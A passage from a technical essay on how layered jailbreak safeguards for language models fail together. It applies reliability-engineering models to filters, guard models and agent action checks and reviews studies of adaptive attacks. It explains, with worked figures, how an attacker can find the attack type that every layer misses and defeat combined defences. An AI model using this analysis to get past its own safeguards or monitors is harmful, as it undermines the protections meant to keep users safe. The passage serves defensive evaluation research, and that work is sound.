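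Testing helps less when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

### Layers with different blind spots

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input that is hard for one program is equally hard for the other, because both come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If inputs that are hard for one program tend to be easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than independent programs would.

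Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the argument over to attackers. Their example was a pair of intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of an attack. For detectors A and B, let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities of missing attack x, and let QA and QB be the averages over all attacks. If the detectors are independent for any given attack, then

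joint miss rate = QA × QB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors and negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. An AI system could have two filters of which one is weak on rare languages and the other on requests framed as fiction. Suppose half of all attacks are of each type:

| Type of attack | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both |
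|---|---|---|---|
| Rare language | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Fiction | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| All attacks | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

The filters have the same overall miss rates as the two layers in the earlier example, but their joint miss rate is 0.36% instead of 6.8%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise designers against simply picking the two detectors with the best individual scores. In their ideal defence in depth, each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

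The last column of the table multiplies the rates within each type and then averages over the types. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requires at least one of the two detectors to have practically the same chance of missing every attack within a type. The other detector's chance can vary by any amount. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) states the same rule for two safety channels in a nuclear reactor and credits it to Littlewood and Miller. The rule also applies to all requests taken together. If one layer in the earlier example missed 10% of the plain requests and 10% of the disguised ones, the joint miss rate would be exactly 1%, however badly the other layer handled disguises.

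An evaluator who doubts that this condition holds can use the smaller of the two filters' miss rates within each type of attack as an upper limit on how often both miss. In the table, the smaller rate is 2% for both types, so the filters together let through at most 2% of the attacks. From the overall rates alone, the evaluator could only have set the limit at 10%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by category of attack for this reason, and found that published tests often gave only averages.

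Bishop and colleagues knew how often one reactor channel failed on each type of demand, but had only an overall failure rate for the software in the other channel. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which as many of the software's failures as possible occur on the demands that the first channel handles worst. Suppose one filter misses 2% of plain requests and 82% of disguised ones, which make up a tenth of requests, and a second filter misses 5% of all requests. In the worst case, all of the second filter's misses are disguised requests. The first filter would miss 82% of these, giving a joint rate of 4.1%, compared with 0.5% from simple multiplication. This calculation still assumes that the filters fail independently within each type, and the true worst case is higher if they don't.

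### How engineers allow for common causes

Reliability engineers rarely know the difficulty of each demand, and often use a rougher method. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause, such as a flood or a design fault, that also disables its twin. The share with a common cause is the beta factor (β). If each of two components fails with probability p, then

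joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a β of 10% gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000, the same as a φ of 0.1 gave earlier. β and φ are nearly equal when the components are equally reliable and have low failure rates.

Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures, or from a checklist of features such as physical separation and differences in technology. In the simplest version of the method, a common cause disables every component at once, so adding more components soon makes little difference. With a beta of 40%, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss about 4.4%, and a third such layer would lower this only to 4.0%.

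Chemical plants use another method, called layer-of-protection analysis, which does multiply failure rates. Analysts consider one accident scenario at a time. Suppose that a plant's cooling fails once in ten years, that an alarm and the operator who responds to it fail one time in ten, and that a relief valve fails one time in 100. The analysts would expect one accident in 10,000 years. They count a layer only if it is independent, meaning that it works regardless of what started the accident and of whether any other layer in the calculation has failed. If the alarm depends on the same controller that stopped the cooling, they leave it out, and the estimate becomes one accident in 1,000 years.

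An AI developer could apply the same test to a list of filters. Two filters that send their text to the same guard model would count as one layer. The test would catch many obvious mistakes, but it only detects shared parts and shared triggers. The layers in the example with plain and disguised requests have neither, yet they jointly miss nearly seven times as many requests as multiplication predicts. Working through one scenario at a time reduces this error, because requests of a single type differ less in difficulty than harmful requests in general.

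### When an opponent chooses the requests

These methods come from fields where nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution and that each input is independent of the one before. Jailbreakers violate both assumptions.

Attackers can choose the difficult requests. In the example with plain and disguised requests, an attacker who has found a good disguise would use it every time. Each layer would then miss 82% of the requests, and 67% would get past both. All the requests would be equally difficult, so φ would be zero and multiplying the miss rates would give the correct answer (0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67). The evaluator would be wrong to use miss rates and a correlation from the old mix of requests.

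Attackers also learn from one attempt to the next. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a security hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. In another of their examples, the number of defences matters less than what they have in common. Guessing a separate password for each of several servers takes several times the effort of guessing one, but if all the servers have the same hidden defect, an attacker who finds it can break into all of them with hardly any extra work.

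Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, though some security specialists have concluded that it doesn't. An attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the defender doesn't know which attack will come next, and probability is the natural way to describe that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini think it helps designers compare systems and check that their decisions fit the evidence, but they don't expect it to forecast how many attacks a system will miss. This seems a fair answer to the objection and supports using the formulas, but it gives no reason to trust rates measured on an earlier set of attacks.

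Results for each type of attack are more useful here than a single average, because an attacker can change the mix of attacks without changing how well the layers handle each type. The evaluator can look for the type with the highest joint miss rate and assume attackers will find it. In the example with rare languages and fiction, an attacker would gain nothing by switching, since both types get through 0.36% of the time. The approach fails if someone invents a type of attack the evaluator didn't test, which is one reason to let attackers work on the whole system.

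### What AI layers may have in common

AI layers have several plausible common causes of failure. The most obvious is a shared base model. If a developer trains the guard model from the same base model that answers the requests, a request that the base model misunderstands could mislead both. A safeguard can also depend directly on the model it protects. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that several of the safeguards they tested do, for instance by reading the model's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to words. They also cite evidence that a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of its answer. An attack that changes those tokens might both defeat the model's refusal and mislead the other safeguards.

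Filters from different companies may still be trained on the same data. If both companies use the same public collections of harmful prompts, their filters could both be weak on a language or topic that those collections leave out. The same could happen if both generate their training examples with the same language model.

A shared definition of harm can make the layers fail together even if every classifier works as its developer intended. If the written policy behind the layers leaves out some kind of dangerous request, all of them will let it through. If the grader follows the same policy, it won't count the answer as a jailbreak either, so the failure won't appear in the results.

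Finally, some disguises hide the purpose of a request from any reader, including a careful human. A filter from another company, or one trained on other data, would do little to catch these requests, but a layer that receives different information has a better chance. The guard that could read images, described in the previous section, stopped nearly all the requests that text-only guards could not read. An output filter has a similar advantage, because a request that looks innocent may still lead to a plainly harmful answer.

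A high correlation between two filters is not enough to identify which of these causes produced it. Two filters with unrelated models and separate training data would still tend to miss the same requests if some requests were much better disguised than others.

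## Do the layers fail on the same requests?

An evaluator can measure how often layers fail together, without knowing why, by testing them on the same inputs. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, and the results depended on which layers were paired. Filters and judges built on language models often missed the same cases. Hand-written rules and a language model mostly missed different ones, at least where the rules covered the subject.

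### Ten attacks and six filters

Xin and colleagues disguised their 417 harmful prompts with ten published attacks, and ran most of the attacks against each of seven models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o. They then tried six filters on the results: Llama Guard, PromptGuard, OpenAI's moderation filter, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. InjecGuard is a small classifier that looks for injected instructions. GradSafe reads only the prompt and looks for a pattern in a language model's internal calculations. The team used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a filter by asking it whether a text was harmful.

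Their main finding is that nearly every attack technique can be detected by at least one filter. This suggests that success rates measured on a bare model overstate the threat to a system with filters. But the finding is about techniques, so it doesn't show how many individual requests would get past a given combination of filters. It also depends on which filter detects the attack. PromptGuard flagged almost every jailbreak, but also every harmless prompt. The o3 results are more convincing, since no attack got more than about 9% of its attempts past o3 on any model. But it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and took about 250 times as long to run as Llama Guard.

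Some of the weaker filters missed very different attacks. In the tests with GPT-4o, GradSafe flagged 79% of the prompts from an attack called TAP and none of those from CodeChameleon. InjecGuard flagged 24% of the TAP prompts and all of the CodeChameleon ones. In an even mix of the two attacks, GradSafe would miss about 60% of the prompts and InjecGuard 38%. At most 10.5% could get past both, because InjecGuard flags every CodeChameleon prompt and GradSafe misses only 21% of the TAP prompts, which make up half the mix. Multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates would give 23%. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example with rare languages and fiction.

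It is less clear whether an operator could use this pair. Xin and colleagues measured false alarms only on plainly worded prompts. If InjecGuard catches CodeChameleon prompts because of their unusual form, it might also block harmless requests in the same form.

### One filter on both the request and the answer

In this study, the same filter checked both the prompt and the answer, except in the case of GradSafe. Xin and colleagues published tables of how often each check flagged an attempt and how often neither did, which they call the pass rate. They did not compare the pass rate with the product of the two miss rates, but readers can do so from the tables.

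The comparison needs some care because a pass rate, unlike a residual attack success rate, includes attempts that the model refused or answered uselessly, as the DeepInception example showed. The output check should pass those attempts.

For the same reason, the pass rates are weak evidence for the team's suggestion that jailbreaks which succeed against the two Llama models are stealthier than others. Pass rates tend to be higher on those models, but the models also resist most of the attacks, and refusals alone would raise the pass rate.

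This problem is much smaller for Mistral-7B because three of the attacks nearly always worked on it. AutoDAN succeeded on 98% of the prompts, PAIR on 94% and TAP on 98%. Almost every answer was therefore harmful, so when a filter passed one, it was almost always a real miss.

Some of the printed pass rates must also be wrong, because they exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. For an attack called ReNeLLM on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flagged 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% could pass both checks, but the printed pass rate is 21%. The three Mistral results for Llama Guard are within their limits, but they could still contain smaller errors.

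| Attack on Mistral-7B | Llama Guard's misses on prompts | Llama Guard's misses on answers | Predicted to pass both | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| PAIR | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |
| TAP | 13% | 31% | 4% | 8% |

Two to three times as many attempts passed both checks as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The correlations between the checks' misses are about 0.37, 0.41 and 0.26. The few unsuccessful attempts can't account for the difference, because even if all of them passed both checks, the joint miss rate among the successful attempts would still be about twice the product of the separate miss rates.

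OpenAI's moderation filter also missed more than predicted on the same three attacks. It missed 37% of AutoDAN attempts (27% predicted), 18% of PAIR attempts (6% predicted) and 28% of TAP attempts (19% predicted). The check on prompts alone missed 29% of the TAP attempts, so the check on answers stopped almost none of those that reached it. One likely reason is the shared definition of harm described in the previous section, since the filter missed 23% of the harmful prompts even when they were undisguised.

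The DrAttack attack is an exception. On Mistral, 26% of its attempts passed both of Llama Guard's checks, slightly less than the predicted 29%. But a third of its attempts had failed against the bare model, so the 26% includes harmless answers as well as harmful ones that Llama Guard missed.

An operator who uses one guard model for both checks should therefore not multiply its two miss rates. The tables don't include results for prompt and answer checks from different developers. The misses of two such checks might overlap less.

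### Rules and language models

Yang compared different kinds of layers for AI agents, which act by using tools such as a command line. One command can delete a database or publish a password, so operators often check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang gave five such checks the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a list of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) acting as judges. Each check could allow an action, give a warning, block the action or send it to a human for review.

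The first results below count a review as a catch:

| Pair | Missed by each | Predicted for both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the miss rates works for the first pair but underestimates the second pair's misses almost fivefold. The rules are slightly less accurate than Haiku but work much better in combination with Opus.

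To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If two layers fail independently, the result is 2. If they fail together less often than that, it is above 2. For Haiku and Opus it is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

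The measure has a minimum, which it reaches when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. For layers with equal miss rates the minimum is 1, but it is higher for unequal layers. If one layer misses 1% of cases and the other 50%, they score 1.74 even though the second adds no protection. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each result. When a review counts as a miss, the minimum is no higher than 1.17 for any pair, so the gap between the two rows here is real:

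| Pair | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Judges from different companies did little better. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the study's three collections of actions. That judge and GPT-5.5 were together worth 1.26 layers when a review counts as a miss, about the same as two Claude models. The DeepSeek judge and the rules were together worth 1.83 layers.

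The pattern also held when the judges' miss rates changed a lot. When reviews count as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat of the test. In the repeat, with reviews counted as misses, two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. A finding about which kinds of layer overlap may stay reliable for longer than any single miss rate.

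None of this proves that the rules and the judges are independent. Yang tested whether the association was small enough to ignore, and no pair passed. For rules with GPT-5.5, only two dangerous actions got past both when reviews counted as catches, so the data fit anything from a negative association to a strong positive one. Pooling the three collections also hides that the typical correlation between rules and judges was about 0.1 in two of them and slightly negative in the third. These values may be due to chance, but even a correlation of 0.1 would noticeably raise the joint miss rate.

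The rules also had an advantage on two of the collections, because the developers had tuned them on one and added missing rules after failures on the other. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in both. They missed 53% in the third collection, which covered cloud services and other subjects outside the standard rules. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

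Yang then tested 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407, counting reviews as misses. On a scale where 0 means the misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rules paired with one judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules and a judge still overlapped less than two judges did, but for both kinds of pair, multiplying the miss rates would have badly underestimated how many snippets got past both checks.

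Yang also examined why the judges overlap. For each pair, the study estimated each action's difficulty from the other layers' mistakes. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the estimate and how reviews counted. The rest could come from something the judges have in common, or from difficulty that the estimate didn't capture.

### What another layer adds

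An operator adding a layer needs to know how many of the existing layers' misses it would catch. The new layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to this. If a review counts as a miss, the three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the rules caught 28 of those and adding GPT-5.5 caught 13, even though GPT-5.5 had the lower miss rate on its own (9.8% against 13.9%).

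Improving a layer may not help the system either. Yang extended the rules with a pack written for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when added to any three of the four judges, the extended rules caught the same additional actions as the original rules. Almost all the improvement was in the cloud collection, where the judges had already caught every newly blocked action. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but for each group of three judges it caught two or three that the group had missed.

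The rule pack also lowered the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. On the cloud collection, the number for the rules paired with one judge fell from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88, although no additional action got past both layers. The rules had become better at cases that were easy for the judges, so their remaining misses overlapped more with the judges' misses. An operator who chose layers by this score alone would reject a harmless improvement that could be valuable if the judges were ever out of service. Yang tested only one such pack, so the result doesn't mean that better rules never help.

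The treatment of reviews can change the answer as well. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, far more than any other check did. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The choice also affects how much it adds to the three Claude judges:

| Added to the three Claude judges | New catches if review counts as caught | New catches if review counts as missed |
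|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 26 | 13 of 32 |
| Rules | 22 of 26 | 28 of 32 |

A fourth judge is as good as the rules by the first count, but less than half as good by the second. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice, each time in favour of GPT-5.5 when reviews counted as catches. The right count depends on whether a human reviews the action before it happens and on how well they decide, which the study did not test. An evaluator of a chatbot faces the same choice if a filter marks a conversation for later review but still gives the user the answer. In that case the attack has succeeded, whatever the reviewer later decides.

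### Safeguards that agree because they do nothing

A high correlation can also come from layers that never act, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used an automated search to find one jailbreak against the unprotected model and one against each safeguard, which gave 800 prompts. They then ran all 800 through each safeguard separately and recorded which attempts produced a harmful answer.

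Two of the safeguards, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability and a probe on an early part of the network, had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts. The user received the unprotected model's answer all 800 times, so the two sets of results were bound to be the same. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two safeguards have identical blind spots or that adding the second is pointless.

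As a simple check, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts and calculating how closely each safeguard's results correlate with the unprotected model's. A correlation near 1 means that the safeguard hardly affects which attempts succeed.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Unprotected model's answer returned | Correlation with unprotected model | Successful attempts |
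|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Probe, early in the network | 0 | 800 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 7 | 793 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Probe, middle of the network | 30 | 770 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Vote over altered copies | 0 | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

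The unprotected model gave a harmful answer to 73.5% of the prompts. Four of the seven safeguards almost always returned that model's answer, and their jailbreak success rates are nearly the same as the model's.

The fourth column also explains most of the correlations between safeguards. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changes how the model answers or blocks most of the prompts, and the smaller of the pair's two values in that column predicts their correlation to within 0.04. An evaluator who published only the correlations would mostly be showing which safeguards were active, though the results would look like a comparison of seven mechanisms.

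Another way to avoid the mistake is to keep only the prompts that succeed against the unprotected model. The first two safeguards would then miss every prompt, so neither column of results would vary and the correlation between them would be undefined. An undefined correlation is more informative than a value of 1.00 because it shows that there is no variation to measure.

The inactivity is partly due to the thresholds, which Alotaibi and Ahmed set so that each of these four safeguards would block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Different thresholds could produce quite different correlations from those in the table.

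The number of blocked prompts was also misleading in the same test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily, because it doesn't show whether those prompts would have succeeded on the unprotected model. The probe in the middle of the network blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.965, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, because many of those prompts would have succeeded.

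These results come from one run per model, so they don't show how much the correlations would vary if the search found other prompts. The main grader also declined to judge 490 of the 6,400 answers in the Vicuna test, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with a second grader only 66% of the time. Grading errors of that size could easily affect small differences between safeguards but are too small to explain the gap between the guard model and the rest.

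### Does it help to mix different kinds of safeguard?

Yang's results are the best evidence that it does. They also suggest that a filter from another company is a poor substitute for one that works differently, because language models from different developers still tend to miss the same actions.

But a layer can work differently from the others and still stop few attacks. Like Yang's rules, the filter for unusual tokens in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study uses no language model, yet it stopped only 7 of the 800 prompts aimed at Vicuna. Yang's rules did well on the dangerous commands they were written to catch and poorly on others. Jailbreaks are probably harder to anticipate, because commands have a fixed syntax that a rule can match, whereas people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways.

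An operator choosing a second layer should therefore run each candidate on the attempts that succeed against the existing system and count how many it stops. A low correlation is a good reason to test a candidate, but this count directly measures what the candidate would add. The operator also has to count the new false refusals. Otherwise PromptGuard would seem to be the best addition to any filter, because the harmless requests it blocks would be ignored.

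### Prompts made for another target

All three studies used prompts or actions that were not tailored to the combination of layers under test. Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues used had been designed to defeat a model's refusal with no filter present. Their designers had no reason to hide requests from a filter, which may be why the filters did so well. The team found that ReNeLLM, which conceals the purpose of a request more carefully, held up better against some of the filters. They also had a limited query budget and could not attack the commercial models extensively.

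The prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test came from searches that each targeted only one safeguard. A prompt made to pass the filter for improbable text has to read naturally, but the search doesn't also select for passing the guard model. When the guard blocks such a prompt, the two safeguards seem to complement each other. An attacker who faced both would look for a prompt that reads naturally and also passes the guard. We can't tell from the shared prompts how hard that would be to find.

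Attacking each safeguard separately and comparing the results doesn't solve this problem. In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed did this and described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs, although each had received different prompts. In the revised version, they explain that such a test shows whether an attacker can get the same harmful information past each safeguard, perhaps with a new prompt each time, but not whether one prompt would get past both. Yang notes that the judges' correlations are similar in size to those in the earlier version, but the two studies measured different things, so one doesn't replicate the other.

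Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checks. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and that a score near two layers offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the cases both layers miss.

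## What changes when the attacker adapts to the whole system?

An attacker can find the cases that every layer misses without knowing how any layer works. It is enough to try several kinds of attack and keep using whichever one produces answers. In an invented example, attackers have three types of attack, A, B and C. Within each type, the layers miss attempts independently of one another:

| Attack type | Share of test set | Missed by input filter | Missed by model refusal | Missed by output filter | Missed by all three |
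|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.8% |
| B | 15% | 5% | 60% | 90% | 2.7% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% |

On this test set, the residual attack success rate is

0.80 × 0.0081 + 0.15 × 0.027 + 0.05 × 0.216 = 0.021

or 2.1%. An attacker who uses only type C succeeds 21.6% of the time, about ten times as often, although nobody has changed any of the layers.

An evaluator could easily overlook type C. The input filter and model refusal do worst against A, and the output filter does worst against B, so someone looking for each layer's weak spot would study those two types. C gets through because no layer is good at stopping it. The only hint in the test results is that C makes up 5% of attempts but half of the successes.

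The average is also a poor guide to what the developer should fix. Suppose the developer halves the input filter's miss rate for type A, from 90% to 45%. The success rate on the test set falls from 2.1% to 1.8%, but an attacker who uses C still succeeds 21.6% of the time. Halving the filter's miss rate for C instead lowers the test set rate to 1.6%, which is only slightly better, but it cuts the attacker's success rate to 10.8%.

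Each layer's share of the credit for blocking attacks also changes. By the first-blocker rule, the output filter stops 65% of the attempts in the test set and the input filter stops 24%. If every attempt is of type C, the output filter's figure falls to 14% and the input filter's rises to 40%. An operator who divides the credit using a fixed attack set can't assume the same division holds for real attackers.

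### How much difference adaptation makes in practice

Yang tested rules for AI agents on unfamiliar subjects and found that miss rates can change a lot even when nobody is trying to get past a layer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, which lets them cause such a change on purpose.

The change can be extreme. At the same threshold, the filter for improbable text that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked all 100 prompts from an attack prepared in advance, but none of 100 prompts from a search that adjusted to the filter. The probe that had blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded requests on Vicuna-7B blocked none of the prompts that the search had adapted to it.

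Other teams have found similar jumps. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences one at a time and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested a layered system that blocked a fixed attack on every request in one set of harmful requests, but let 71% through once the attack took account of its layers.

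The problem is older than chatbots. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three combined defences for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Two combinations used parts designed to work together, and the third used three unrelated defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three with small changes to the images.

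Fixed attack sets remain popular partly because the alternatives also have problems. Luo and Han chose their five attacks by testing them on models with no added defences. They explain that picking attacks to suit particular defences could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would have cost too much. They concentrated on weaker models partly because, in pilot runs, the attacks they had collected hardly ever worked on the strongest commercial ones.

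### A limit that survives adaptation

Evaluators can still set one limit on what an adaptive attacker achieves. It follows from the earlier point that the joint miss rate is at most the smallest single miss rate. Let R(a) be the success rate of attack a against the whole system, and let mᵢ(a) be the share of its attempts that layer i misses. For every attack and every layer, R(a) ≤ mᵢ(a). Therefore, for each layer i,

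highest R(a) over all attacks ≤ highest mᵢ(a) over all attacks

The evaluator can use whichever layer makes the right-hand side smallest, so the best attack on the whole system succeeds no more often than the best attack on its strongest layer.

The limit is useful if at least one layer is strong against every type of attack. If the best possible attack on the output filter gets through 3% of the time, the whole system lets through at most 3%, however weak the other layers are. The limit is much less useful in the invented example, because every layer misses some type of attack 90% of the time. The output filter misses only 17% of the test set, but an attacker can avoid most of its blocks by using type B.

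Setting the limit separately for each type of attack, as in the earlier example with two filters, tightens it to 1% for A, 5% for B and 60% for C. An attacker who settles on one type will therefore succeed at most 60% of the time. Unlike the 21.6% figure, this limit doesn't depend on the layers failing independently within a type.

Both limits assume that each layer behaves in the full system as it did in its own test. This holds if the layers only pass or block text, but it can fail if one changes the request or the answer. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) describes a case in which a later defence makes an earlier one ineffective by overriding its changes. An evaluator who had measured the earlier defence by itself would set the limit too low.

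The right-hand side also refers to the best attack that exists, but testers can only measure the best one they have found. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Llama-2-7B show how large the difference can be. Their search succeeded on about 15% of requests when the model had no safeguards, and on 50% when the model was behind a safeguard that takes a vote over altered copies of the request. When they gave the prompts from one run of the second search to the unprotected model, 42% worked. The first search had therefore missed most of the possible jailbreaks, and 15% was far too low to use as an upper limit.

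### Three ways to attack the same safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that evaluators can easily confuse:

1. The harmful requests for which an attacker can get past each safeguard separately, using a new prompt each time.
2. The prompts that get past two safeguards at once.
3. The success rate of an attacker who faces the assembled system.

Suppose one filter catches every request disguised as fiction and another catches every request disguised as computer code. An attacker who faces only one filter can use the disguise it misses and succeed every time. But the other filter catches those prompts, so an attacker who faces both needs a third disguise, and the separate attacks don't show whether one exists.

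The previous section covered the results for shared prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the other two quantities using the same seven safeguards, two models and 100 harmful requests. They made Vicuna the main test because Llama-2 refuses more readily, and a safeguard that never fails gives no information about when safeguards fail together. They ran the automated search three times against each safeguard, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and did the same against several assembled systems.

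With no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of attempts on Vicuna. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, with success rates between 72% and 75%. The vote over altered copies lowered the rate to 65%, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

The separate attacks mostly succeeded on the same requests. For pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't show that the safeguards shared blind spots, because two runs of the search against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded this by more than 0.03. Differences in difficulty between the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2.

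### What happened when the safeguards were together

Next, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared each assembled system with a prediction from the separate attacks. For the prediction, they counted a request as a success only if the attacker had got past every safeguard separately. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Safeguards | Success against them together | Predicted from separate attacks | Success against the strongest one alone |
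|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Filters for improbable text and unusual tokens | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and instruction to refuse | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Filter for unusual tokens and vote over copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The comparison for all seven safeguards rests on only a few successful attacks, so it can't show much. In the other five rows, the attacker succeeded more often against the assembled system than predicted from the separate attacks. For example, against the six safeguards without the guard model, the exact success rate was 57.3%, compared with a predicted 47.3%.

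None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The small excesses in the last column don't contradict the limit derived above, because a search finds only some of the jailbreaks that exist, and the differences are well within what 300 attempts could produce by chance. The result is also weak evidence about pairing in general, because these pairs had hardly any protection to combine. In every pair, at least one safeguard had made no measurable difference on its own, and in three pairs neither had.

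Together, the six safeguards let through 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the strongest of them alone. This was an improvement of 7 points, rather than the 17 predicted from the separate attacks.

### Did the safeguards weaken each other?

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, which don't show up when each safeguard is tested separately. But luck in the search could produce much of that difference.

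A search may find a jailbreak for a given request on one run and miss it on the next. The prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, so a single chance miss excludes it. The result for the assembled system comes from only one search per request, so it loses fewer requests this way. This makes the prediction too low even if the safeguards have no effect on each other. Repeating the experiment wouldn't cancel the error, because it always goes in the same direction. That may be why the prediction was too low in all three repeats for all five systems.

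Alotaibi and Ahmed did not calculate how large this effect would be, but their figures allow an estimate. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests, and their successes have a correlation of 0.62. The formula for joint misses gives the share of requests on which both runs succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Neither run has any safeguards, so nothing can interact. Yet the method used for the predictions would give 67% for a system on which a single run achieves 74%. This 7-point shortfall is close to those for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points.

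The filters for improbable text and unusual tokens only pass or block a prompt, and so do the two probes. Any prompt that gets past both members of either of these pairs would also get past each member alone, so if the searches had found every possible jailbreak, the assembled pair could not have let through more requests than predicted. The shortfalls for these two pairs, about 7 points each, must therefore come from variation between searches, in the model's answers and in the grading. The pairs that included a safeguard able to change the model's answers had shortfalls of about the same size.

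The prediction for six safeguards combines six searches, so there are more chances for an unlucky search to lower it. The correlation between two runs doesn't determine how often all six would succeed. But if a given request is equally likely to yield a jailbreak on each run, all six must succeed on between 44% and 64% of requests. This is at least 10 points below 74%, and the prediction was 10 points too low. The match is only rough, because one of the six safeguards did lower the success rate.

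On Llama-2, the system without the guard model let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Luck could again explain a large part of the difference. Two runs on the unprotected model each succeed on about 15% of requests, but both would succeed on the same request only about 6% of the time.

The safeguards may have interacted, but this comparison can't separate interaction from luck. Evaluators should still attack the assembled system, as Alotaibi and Ahmed advise, instead of combining the results of separate attacks. To find out whether the safeguards weaken each other, an evaluator would need to run several searches against each one, estimate the chance of success for each request, and compare those chances with results from the same number of searches against the whole system.

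### A second attack and a different weak point

In the tests so far, the guard model did nearly all the blocking. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the separate attacks on Vicuna with a second kind of automated search. The second search tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, while the first had tried 720.

| Safeguard | Success of first search | Success of second search |
|---|---|---|
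| None | 74% | 22% |
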